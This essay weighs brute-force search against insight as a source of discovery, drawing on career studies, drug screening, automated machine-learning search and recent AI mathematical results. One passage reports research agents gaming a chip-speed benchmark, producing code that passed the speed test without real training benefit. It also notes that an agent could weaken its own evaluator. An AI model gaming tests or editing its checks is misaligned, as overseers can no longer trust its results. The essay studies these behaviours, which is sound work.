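The assumption that Q stays constant over a career turned out to be too simple. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists. Each of a person's three best works came at a random point in their career, as in the earlier study, but the three tended to come close together. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as expected by chance.

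Liu and colleagues explained this with a model in which people have a normal level of performance and, for a limited period, a higher one, called a hot streak. When they fitted the model to scientists' careers, 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and around two thirds of those had only one. A streak usually lasted about four years. Because it could begin at any point in a career, the best paper could also appear at any point.

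Scientists published no more than usual during a hot streak. Their results improved without more attempts, which is hard to explain if only the number of attempts matters. Insight would explain it, since someone who has understood something new can get several good papers out of it. But a lucky find would also explain it, and citation counts don't distinguish the two.

*Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that scientists tended to work on an unusually wide range of topics before a hot streak and then concentrate on a few. When wide exploration was followed by focused work, a streak was 19% more likely than usual to begin. Either exploration or focused work alone made a streak less likely. The topic they settled on tended not to be the newest, the most cited or the most popular of those they had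 tried.

This looks like search followed by a well-judged choice. But the streak could also cause the focus, because a scientist who happens to find something good will naturally stop exploring and work on it.

### Whether publishing more makes papers better

*Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2010) examined the work of 26,273 Italian academics in the sciences, medicine and engineering from 2001 to 2005. It compared each paper's citations with the average for its field and year. Total citations grew as the number of papers to the power 1.248, so an academic with twice as many papers had about 2.4 times as many citations, or 19% more per paper. This contradicts the equal-odds rule, under which average citations per paper shouldn't change with output.

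Citations to the best paper rose more slowly, as the number of papers to the power 0.64, so having twice as many papers was associated with 56% more citations for the best one. Extra attempts would account for most of this increase if luck varies as much as it did among the physicists Sinatra and colleagues studied. In that case, going from five papers to ten raises the best paper's citations by about 44% without any difference in ability. *Does Quantity Make a Difference?* (2015), which covers 37,114 Swedish researchers, also reports that people with more papers are more likely to have a very highly cited one.

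None of this shows that a given scientist would do better work by publishing more. Ability may itself lead people to publish more, and success brings grants, students and co-authors, which lead to more papers. Abramo and colleagues mention that when Australia funded its universities according to how many papers they published, the universities published more between 1990 and 1998, but the relative quality of the papers fell. A scientist's past hit rate may therefore not hold once they start producing papers just to raise their count.

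### Simultaneous discovery

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both proposed. They asked whether such inventions were inevitable once the knowledge they depended on existed, in which case no particular person's insight would be essential.

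The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 cases in 1961. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, then compared them with what chance would produce if 1,000 blindfolded people each reached for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The number of people reaching for each apple would follow a Poisson distribution, with several people reaching for some apples and nobody reaching for others.

| People who find the same thing | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's cases |
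|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Outside his count |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

Simonton found that the Poisson distribution explains almost all the variation in both Merton's data and Ogburn and Thomas's. In a later analysis of 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors, chance was the best explanation, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius. He pointed out that the chance model also counts against the idea that discoveries are inevitable, because it implies that a large share of possible discoveries are never made. In the table, more than a third of the apples stay on the tree, so an idea of the kind Byrnes expects could still be missing.

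The close fit is less impressive than it looks because nobody can check the first two rows, which contain nearly three quarters of the cases. Historians also have to decide when two discoveries are the same. And the discoverers drew on expertise rather than searching blindly. Newton and Leibniz, for example, both knew the mathematics of their time very well and understood what they had found. Simultaneous discovery suggests that an insight becomes fairly likely once enough well-prepared people are working on a problem, so the number of such people matters. It doesn't suggest that they could have succeeded without the preparation.

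Merton also accounted for exceptional ability. He counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that other people had made independently, and those other people numbered about 30. In his account, a genius does the work of many less gifted scientists, who would probably have made the same discoveries eventually. The Q model similarly implies that a certain number of extra attempts can make up for a gap in ability.

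### Drug screening

The drug industry is a better test of brute-force search than most of science, because drug companies routinely screen huge numbers of chemical compounds, while most scientists can't try thousands of ideas. Jack Scannell and colleagues estimated in 2012 that new methods had let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

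Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). A company can't try every compound on patients, so it uses cheaper tests, for example on proteins, cells or animals. Scannell and Bosley measured a test's quality by how closely its results correlate with what later happens in patients. They calculated that when good drugs are rare, a 0.1 change in that correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds screened. Many people in the industry would regard a 0.1 change as too small to notice.

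A simplified calculation shows why. If the compounds' test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the top-scoring compound is the expected top score multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. The table gives that quality in standard deviations above the average compound.

| Compounds tested | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
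| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 1.76 | 2.20 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

A company that screens a thousand compounds using a test with a 0.6 correlation to how well they work does as well as one that screens a million using a test with a 0.4 correlation. Screening more compounds mostly finds ones that score higher on the test, and many compounds score well on a poor test for reasons unrelated to how well they work.

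The discovery of Prontosil, the first sulfa drug, depended on the choice of test. Gerhard Domagk's team at the German company Bayer found it in the early 1930s by giving one dye after another to infected mice. Prontosil doesn't kill bacteria in a test tube, because the body first has to break it down into the active substance, so a laboratory that tested dyes only in test tubes would have missed it no matter how many it tried.

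Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average test has got worse over time. Good tests lead to good treatments, which give companies less reason to keep working on those diseases, so the diseases that remain are the ones without good tests. If they are right, drug discovery is limited mainly by how fast people invent better tests, and inventing one usually requires some understanding of the disease. This supports the insight view, but the insight is needed to build the evaluator. A company that already has a good test can still gain a lot from screening more compounds.

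### Ideas getting harder to find

Other fields besides drug research also need more work for each advance than they used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, and the economic growth from each unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41.

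In the chip industry, more effort made up for the falling return per researcher. Supporters of the search view can take this as evidence that enough extra attempts keep progress going after the easy ideas run out, while supporters of the insight view can answer that a fixed number of researchers would have produced less and less. The figures fit both readings because Bloom and colleagues measured effort as research spending adjusted for researchers' wages, which doesn't separate thinking from trial and error.

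The size of the decline also depends on how one measures progress. Bloom and colleagues treated each doubling as an equal step, so going from one billion transistors to two billion counts the same as going from two thousand to four thousand. If they had counted the transistors added instead, they would have found that researchers had become vastly more productive.

### From scientists to machines

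The drug-screening calculation applies to any search with an imperfect evaluator, including searches by machines. The career studies depend more on facts about people. A scientist's Q changes little over decades, and nobody can copy it. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model and replace them all with a better one, so it can raise ability and the number of attempts together, whereas a university that wants more attempts has to hire more people, who may be less able than the ones it already has.

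Scientists' papers and the candidates in an automated search are also different kinds of attempt. A paper has usually been through months of thought, comments from colleagues and peer review. Most search candidates have had none of this, so their hit rate could be far lower. Scientists in different laboratories are more independent of one another than copies of one model are.

An AI system could nevertheless write the 13,000 papers that an average physicist would need to match the best of 100 papers by a colleague three standard deviations higher in Q. But somebody would have to find the best one. Other scientists sorted the physicists' papers by reading and citing them over ten years. Suppose a quick automatic test did the sorting instead, and its scores had a correlation of 0.5 with a paper's real quality on the scale of the Q model. The top-scoring paper out of 13,000 would then, on average,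 be only about as good as the actual best of 25.

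## Whether automated machine-learning search finds more than its designers put in

Machine learning suits automated search better than most sciences, because a computer can both build a candidate and test it. Researchers have run such searches on a large scale since 2016, so there is now a fair record of the results. When a search succeeds, some of the credit may belong to the people who chose its search space and evaluator, so it matters how much those people already knew.

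### Architecture search

Architecture search looks for a good design for a neural network. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to design others. For each layer, the controller picked a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters from four options each, and chose which earlier layers to take input from. The system trained a network with that design and measured its accuracy on images not used in training. If the accuracy was high, the controller became more likely to make the same choices.

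Zoph and Le's system trained 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that this took 800 chips two weeks. The best design got 3.65% of images wrong, close to the 3.46% for the best human design in their comparison. A 15-layer network with 64 options per layer has about 10²⁷ possible designs, so the search tried almost none of them.

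But its designers had chosen the options well. Filters of these sizes and links that skip over layers were human inventions that already worked. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the search method contributed. They picked designs at random from the search space of DARTS, a leading method, and stopped training any that looked poor early on. On CIFAR-10 they reached an error of 2.85%, while the published figure for ENAS, another leading method, was 2.89%. DARTS still did somewhat better. They then let all the designs share one set of trained weights, which greatly reduces the computation needed to test each design. With this change, random search set a record for architecture search on a language benchmark and came close to the best result on images.

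Random picking can do so well when good designs are common in the search space. If 5% of the designs are nearly as good as the best one, 60 random picks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Most of the credit probably belongs to the people who drew up the space, because they filled it with good designs.

### Searching for learning rules

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) gave the search much less to start from. The search began with empty programs and built complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. It repeatedly changed programs at random and kept those that did best on small tasks. It arrived at neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's numbers step by step to reduce its error. When it started from an existing program, it found something like dropout, a well-known way to stop a network from memorising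 its training data.

Good programs are so rare in this search space that random sampling would be hopeless. Evolutionary search found them because it could keep partial successes, like the burglar in Herbert Simon's example who opens a safe one dial at a time by listening for clicks. This is evidence that a search can find ideas that nobody programmed into it, but researchers had known about these particular ideas for years.

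*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) produced something new. An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change a network's numbers after each measurement of its error. Researchers at Google searched over programs for such rules, starting from AdamW, the usual choice, and found one they named Lion. For each number in the network, Lion computes

sign(0.9m + 0.1g),

where g is the gradient, which shows how the error changes as that number rises, and m is a running average of earlier gradients. It then moves the number a fixed distance in the opposite direction, so a steep slope moves it no further than a gentle one. AdamW keeps two running averages for every number and Lion keeps only one, which saves memory.

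Lion's discoverers also had to work on the evaluator, because they tested candidates on small tasks and many rules that won there did much less well on large ones. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, describes as a strength that people can read and analyse Lion's rule, but warns that a rule found on small tasks needs careful checking at many model sizes. The same problem makes research taste valuable when developers choose their large runs.

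In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that an automated search had found a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. People normally decide what such a system should predict, such as how much reward it can expect from its present position. Here, some of the systems' predictions had no assigned meaning, and a second network learned to set targets for them. The search trained many systems on video games and adjusted the second network in whatever direction increased their reward. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules on the Atari games used in the search and also did well on games the search had never used.

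This may be the best example so far of an automated search finding a method its designers didn't have in mind. The search wasn't brute force, because it could calculate how a small change to the rule would affect learning. Unlike Lion, the rule is a neural network, so researchers have only partly worked out what it does.

### How code evolution and autoresearch work

These searches all needed someone to build a search space out of pieces that a program could recombine. A language model can write any program, so in code evolution the space has no formal limit. Suppose the problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A typical system works like this:

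1. People write a description of the problem and an evaluator, which checks that no circles overlap or stick out and then adds up the radii.
2. The system picks a few earlier programs, favouring those that scored well or that differ from the rest, and shows them to a language model.
3. The model writes a new program or edits an old one.
4. The system runs the program, and the evaluator scores the circles it produces.
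5. The program joins the collection, and the system goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025.

In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simpler loop called autoresearch. It improves a single script instead of a collection of programs, and the script trains a language model with about 50 million parameters. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) describes how each round works. A large language model reads the best version of the script so far and proposes a change, with one sentence on why it should help. The computer then trains the small model for five minutes and measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text, where fewer is better. The loop keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. One chip can run nearly 300 rounds a day.

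This design has two weaknesses. Because the loop accepts only improvements, it rejects changes that make results worse at first but would allow better ones later. And the evaluator rewards whatever learns fastest in five minutes on one chip, which may not be what learns best in a month on thousands of chips.

### What the evolutionary part adds

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether the evolutionary part of code evolution improves results enough to justify its complexity. They used two simpler methods, neither of which uses scores to choose which programs to build on. The simplest repeatedly asks a language model for a program and keeps the best one at the end. The other shows the model three earlier programs, picked at random from those that ran without errors. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, on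 nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method.

Repeated asking matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the version with random examples did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a repeat might change these counts, but they found much the same in other fields. For example, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems.

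Repeatedly asking a language model is still very different from blind search, because the model was trained on a great deal of mathematics, so p is far higher than for random programs. The result suggests that the model provides most of the selectivity and that the method for choosing parents adds little.

How people set up the problem had a larger effect. In one of the nine problems, the goal is to minimize a quantity that measures how far from zero a function and its Fourier transform can both still be negative. The best human result was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it to 0.3521. All four searched the same space, in which four polynomials make up the function. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to keep the arithmetic stable. With the same $20, all three methods they tested then reached 0.3482. Changing the space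 lowered the value about twenty times as much as the earlier search had.

They also tested the reverse by banning circles with a radius above 0.1 from the packing problem. All three methods then reached exactly the same total, 2.514, while good solutions without the ban reach about 2.64.

People also supply knowledge through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve comes with expert hints for circle packing, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It found its best known packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both simple methods worse, possibly because ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote them to prevent that system's typical mistakes.

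One problem does show a limit to low-budget sampling. The task is to arrange as many non-overlapping spheres as possible so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. People had reached 592 and AlphaEvolve reached 593, but ShinkaEvolve got only 402 and the simple methods 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so it's hard to say which made the difference.

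### When the evaluator is noisy

Gideoni and colleagues also searched for the best way to combine several calls to a language model when answering competition mathematics questions. The searches scored each candidate on 30 questions, asked three times each. The top-scoring candidates did more than ten percentage points worse on the next year's questions. A hand-written method that asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer dropped only about five points and outscored them all.

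The next year's questions may have been harder, but that can't explain why the winners fell further. As in drug screening, a search that tries many candidates on an unreliable test tends to pick the luckiest ones. Gideoni and colleagues got a better result by retesting the top fifth of candidates on more questions. The new winner did about as well as the simple human method of taking the most common of ten answers, but not clearly better.

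### Language models against classical optimizers

Many of autoresearch's changes are to numbers, such as how fast the model learns, and programs that tune numbers existed long before language models. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They took 14 settings from his script, including the number of layers and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each adjustment. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one chip and ran it three times.

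The classical method TPE keeps a statistical record of which settings went with good scores and tries similar ones. CMA-ES samples settings from a region around its current best guess, then moves and reshapes that region towards the ones that worked. Neither contains any knowledge of neural networks. The table gives average final scores, and lower is better.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
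|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Language model choosing settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Language model editing the script (Qwen3.5-27B) | Whole script | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Language model editing the script (Claude Opus 4.6) | Whole script | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
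| Hybrid with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

In the fixed space, the language model did worse than random search. It settled in one small region early and made only slight changes after that. Two other methods that use language models varied their proposals more, but about half of their trials crashed because the chip ran out of memory. Random search crashed about as often, even though these methods, unlike random search, were given a list of every earlier crash. TPE crashed in only 11% of trials.

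The language model did much better when it could rewrite the whole script. With Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, it came within 0.0002 of TPE's result, a gap about one-tenth the size of the variation between TPE's own runs. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agents still fall short of the best classical methods. For Opus 4.6, the difference is too small to support that conclusion, and developers have released much stronger models since.

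The hybrid, called Centaur, uses CMA-ES to propose settings, but on 30% of trials a language model is given CMA-ES's internal state and can change the proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 133,143, and the language model changed it to 131,072, a power of two that suits the chip. The language model also limited every layer to shorter stretches of text, which saves memory. The trial got the best score of that run so far.

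Simon attributed selectivity to feedback and experience. CMA-ES relies on feedback and the language model mostly on experience, and a hybrid of the two did best. But the hybrid's lead over TPE was tiny with the open Qwen model and clear only with Opus 4.6. The share of proposals each one made also mattered. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of them, the hybrid scored 0.9902, hardly better than the starting settings.

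Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, got a similar result with a different combination. A language model proposes candidates, and a statistical model predicts how well each will do and how uncertain that prediction is. The system uses these predictions to choose which candidates to test. On the autoresearch task, the combination improved the score 2.4 times as much as a language model alone did.

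### Ten thousand experiments and four bugs

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li 2026) describes a much longer search, in which agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 10,469 experiments over 27 days on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose among 108,000 combinations of network parts and training options, plus continuous settings such as the learning rate. After 50 trials, the agents' search had reached a score of 0.985 out of 1, and random search had reached 0.965. After 100 trials, the agents' score had not changed, and random search had reached 0.975.

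The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Li counts their trials from the last of four bug fixes, when the agents could already draw on more than 7,000 earlier experiments, while random search started from nothing. Li also developed Orze, the software that ran the experiments, and so has an interest in the result. The same article gives 0.9245 as the best validation score of the whole project, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.985 after 50 trials.

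The agents' most valuable finding was that V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, works better on this task than networks trained on still images. All of the top 100 experiments used it. Choosing it showed some research taste, since a collision unfolds over time. But the search space contained only six networks, so random search would try V-JEPA 2 in about one of every six trials. Li's best results from random search also all used it.

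Much of the progress over the 27 days came from fixing bugs. One bug had scored 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. Another made the program ignore the agents' choice of loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Around the time of these fixes, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245. The agents repaired crashed experiments on the first attempt in 52 of 64 cases, but these bugs caused no crashes. They produced misleading scores, and people had to find out why. More trials wouldn't have helped, since each would have had the same fault.

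### Whether discoveries grow with compute

After the last fix, Li's best score rose slowly towards its estimated ceiling. The remaining gap shrank in proportion to 1/N^0.11, where N is the number of experiments. At that rate, halving the gap takes about 550 times as many experiments. The estimate comes from a single run on one task, but it suggests that the last improvements within a fixed space can require a very large number of experiments.

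Yixiu Liu and colleagues made a much more optimistic claim in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025). Their system, ASI-Arch, used language models to invent, program and test designs for linear attention, which needs less compute than the standard method transformers use to relate words to one another. It ran 1,773 experiments using 20,000 hours of chip time, and the researchers reported that 106 of its designs beat the existing ones. The number of successful designs rose steadily with the compute used, a relationship they called the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery.

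Critics objected that the improvements were small, the models were tiny, and the title greatly overstated the results. The scaling law is also less surprising than it sounds, because successes rise in a straight line whenever the success rate stays the same. The steady rise does suggest that ASI-Arch's success rate, about 6%, didn't fall much during the search, as it would have if ideas had run out. But a count of successes doesn't measure their size. A hundred designs that each beat the same old design by a little may be much less useful than a hundred improvements that build on one another.

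### Searching for a better way to search

An AI system that can improve a training script may also be able to improve the program that does the searching. Qu and Lu tried this on autoresearch. They first ran the plain loop three times, for 30 rounds each, with a DeepSeek model. In every run, the model found the same two small improvements within three rounds and then kept proposing them, with up to 22 failures in a row. The 30 attempts in each run were therefore far from independent, and most were wasted.

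Qu and Lu then added an outer loop in which the same model reviewed the search. In one version, the model could only tune the search, for example by freezing settings that had stopped helping. In another, it could also write new search code. One piece of code it wrote kept a list of recent changes and blocked the search from trying anything similar for several rounds.

| What the outer loop did | Improvement in each run (bits per byte) | Average |
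|---|---|---|
| No outer loop | 0.009, 0.008, 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Tuned the search | 0.000, 0.010, 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Tuned it and wrote new search code | 0.065, 0.011, 0.058 | 0.045 |
| Wrote new search code that never took effect | 0.001, 0.063, 0.039 | 0.034 |

On average, new search code together with tuning helped five times as much as the plain loop, while tuning alone didn't help. But nearly all of the gain came from using a smaller batch size, which lets the model make more adjustments in its five minutes. The plain loop had tried a larger batch, which failed, and never tried a smaller one. The tuning version made this worse by freezing the batch size after the failure. Two of the three runs with working new code found the smaller batch, but so did two of the three runs in the last row, where the new code never took effect. The outer loop may have helped, but with only three runs per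 version, the difference could easily be luck.

An ordinary optimizer could also have made this find. Two of Qu and Lu's successful runs settled on a batch size of 131,072. In Ferreira and colleagues' example, CMA-ES proposed 133,143, which the language model then rounded.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a complete research agent and got stronger results. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code around a language model. This code decides which experiment to build on and what information the model sees. The model stays the same. After each rewrite, the new version of the agent works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget. It replaces the old version only if it does better on data the agent can't see.

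In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that people at Weco AI, the researchers' company, had spent two years developing scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat that human-built agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks.

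The final agent also cheated less on a separate set of tasks, in which the agents had to write fast code for AI chips. Its code did well on the speed test without delivering the same benefit in real training in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the original agent and 39% for the human-built one.

An engineer would recognise most of the accepted changes. The final agent divides its attempts among five styles of solution, and every few steps it develops the best solution so far in a different style. It also gives the language model a short summary instead of the full history, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter. One added rule, meant to guard against lucky high scores, never changed which solution the agent picked. None of this needed a new theory, but the combination matched or beat two years of expert work, which is strong evidence for search.

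Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. They put a version from the middle of the run in charge of further rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the runs varied too much to show a difference.

### Choosing the space and the evaluator

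Yu and colleagues distinguish exploration, in which a search tests uncertain candidates it can already reach, from discovery, in which it changes which candidates it can reach. In these terms, Zoph and Le's controller explored, while the step from four polynomials to eight was a discovery made by people.

*OPTScientist* (2026), which describes a system that searches for optimizers, points out that a narrow search space yields only variants of known methods, while free search over code produces many invalid programs. Ferreira and colleagues saw the second problem with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model whose edits to the training script failed about nine times in ten. *OPTScientist* uses a restricted programming language that enforces the rules a valid optimizer has to follow. Designing such a language takes a good understanding of what optimizers have in common.

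An agent that can edit all the code could in principle widen the search space itself. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked how often agents do. The researchers gave six AI systems, at various levels of reasoning effort, ten real research projects, each with its own method for training or modifying a model. An agent had four hours on one chip to improve the method. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agent had never had access to. On their scale, the original method scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

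Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 changed only things like the length of training or the size of the model, and they averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed what the model learns from or how it learns, and they averaged 0.226. Agents set to reason for longer made such changes more often, from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. More capable agents may both attempt such changes and do everything else better, so the changes may not account for the whole difference. Of all 290 attempts, 124 scored below the existing method. The best system in the test, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, and stronger models have come out since August.

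So agents can already move beyond the obvious settings, and they do so more often when they have more compute for reasoning. They have had much less control over the evaluator. People chose the tests in all of these studies, and in AIDE² they also fixed the rule for accepting a rewrite. In one small exception, an accepted rewrite in AIDE² included a patch for a scoring script that counted every test case as a failure whenever a single one crashed. The patch was a genuine repair, and an agent that noticed such faults could have helped Li's project. But an agent that can repair its own test could also make the test easier, so developers have good reason to keep the evaluator out of its reach.

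## Whether AI's recent mathematical discoveries came from search or insight

Mathematics, unlike machine learning, doesn't need anyone to design an evaluator, because a proof is either valid or it isn't. This makes it easier to ask where a discovery came from. Several recent results have some public record of how many attempts the AI made, what guided them and whether people could explain the result afterwards.

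### AlphaEvolve and its expert users

In 2025 AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's code-evolution system, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. Code evolution suits such problems because a computer can score an answer immediately.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). In some cases it also turned answers for a few input sizes into a formula for every size, which is closer to an explanation than a single good construction is.

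AlphaEvolve's performance often depended on experts' hints and on how they formulated the problem. Similarly, in Gideoni and colleagues' tests, allowing eight polynomials instead of four mattered more than the search method. Experts also had to write the evaluator carefully, because if it checked a condition only at sample points, the search could find programs that broke the condition between those points. So these results came from search, but people did much to determine which candidates it tried and kept.

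### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps that use polynomials (sums of terms such as 3x²y) to turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, points very close together never land on the same spot, so the map can be undone locally. The conjecture is that another polynomial map can then undo the whole map.

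On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard, announced that this is false. He had used Claude Fable 5, which worked on the problem during the football World Cup final, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. The counterexample turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

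2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on his blog, What's new, that the counterexample could be verified extremely quickly, but he thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he notes that the determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel, while a general map of the same degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust.

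The counterexample has only 16 terms when multiplied out, with whole-number coefficients between −3 and 12. But a blind search limited to 16 terms and whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12 would still have about 3 × 10⁴⁹ maps to try. Swapping or rescaling the variables gives other counterexamples, but almost certainly far too few for a blind search to succeed.

Near misses don't help much either. A map whose determinant has one unwanted term left is not a counterexample, and removing that term may bring back a hundred others. A search that rewards maps for having few unwanted terms would probably collect reversible maps, which are no use as counterexamples. Every reversible polynomial map has a constant determinant, so even simple ones such as (x, y + x², z) get a perfect score.

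Guessing the right structure makes the problem far smaller. Dividing x by a number t and multiplying y by t and z by t² multiplies the three outputs of the counterexample by t², t and 1/t. A polynomial map of this degree with that symmetry has only 26 coefficients, and at most 36 terms of its determinant have to cancel. A computer might well solve this smaller problem, but someone would first have to think of looking for that symmetry.

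Tao gives a fuller, geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. But if the two factors have no root in common, a small change to the cubic doesn't affect which roots belong to which factor, so the multiplication can be undone locally. This map has the two properties a counterexample needs, but it is defined on the wrong kind of space. Mathematicians therefore have to find a three-dimensional slice of that space that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Up to symmetry, there are only three kinds of slice to try, and one of them works. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why it does.

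People generalized and explained the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after Alpöge found it using AI. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that an infinite family of counterexamples followed within a day and a geometric explanation within four. Gao then extended the construction to every dimension above two. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) found a route using only elementary mathematics. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found his example, beyond the use of AI. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained to Fortune in July 2026 that current AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why".

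Brute force is a very poor explanation for this result, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Fable found it through geometric insight, by guessing a symmetry and solving the equations, or in some other way. Fable has been unable to repeat the success in two dimensions, the case mathematicians care about most. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, mentions a month of discussions with chatbots about that case and reports that neither people nor AI have found a proof or a counterexample.

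### An algorithm found during another task

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of n places in a network takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had failed to lower either exponent for so long that they built a theory on the assumption that neither could be lowered.

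*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The algorithm has no practical benefit for now, because its constant factors are enormous and, for a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n². The theoretical consequences are much larger, because researchers had spent years proving that many other problems were as hard as these. Those proofs provide methods for converting one problem into another, so this one algorithm led to faster algorithms for dozens of problems.

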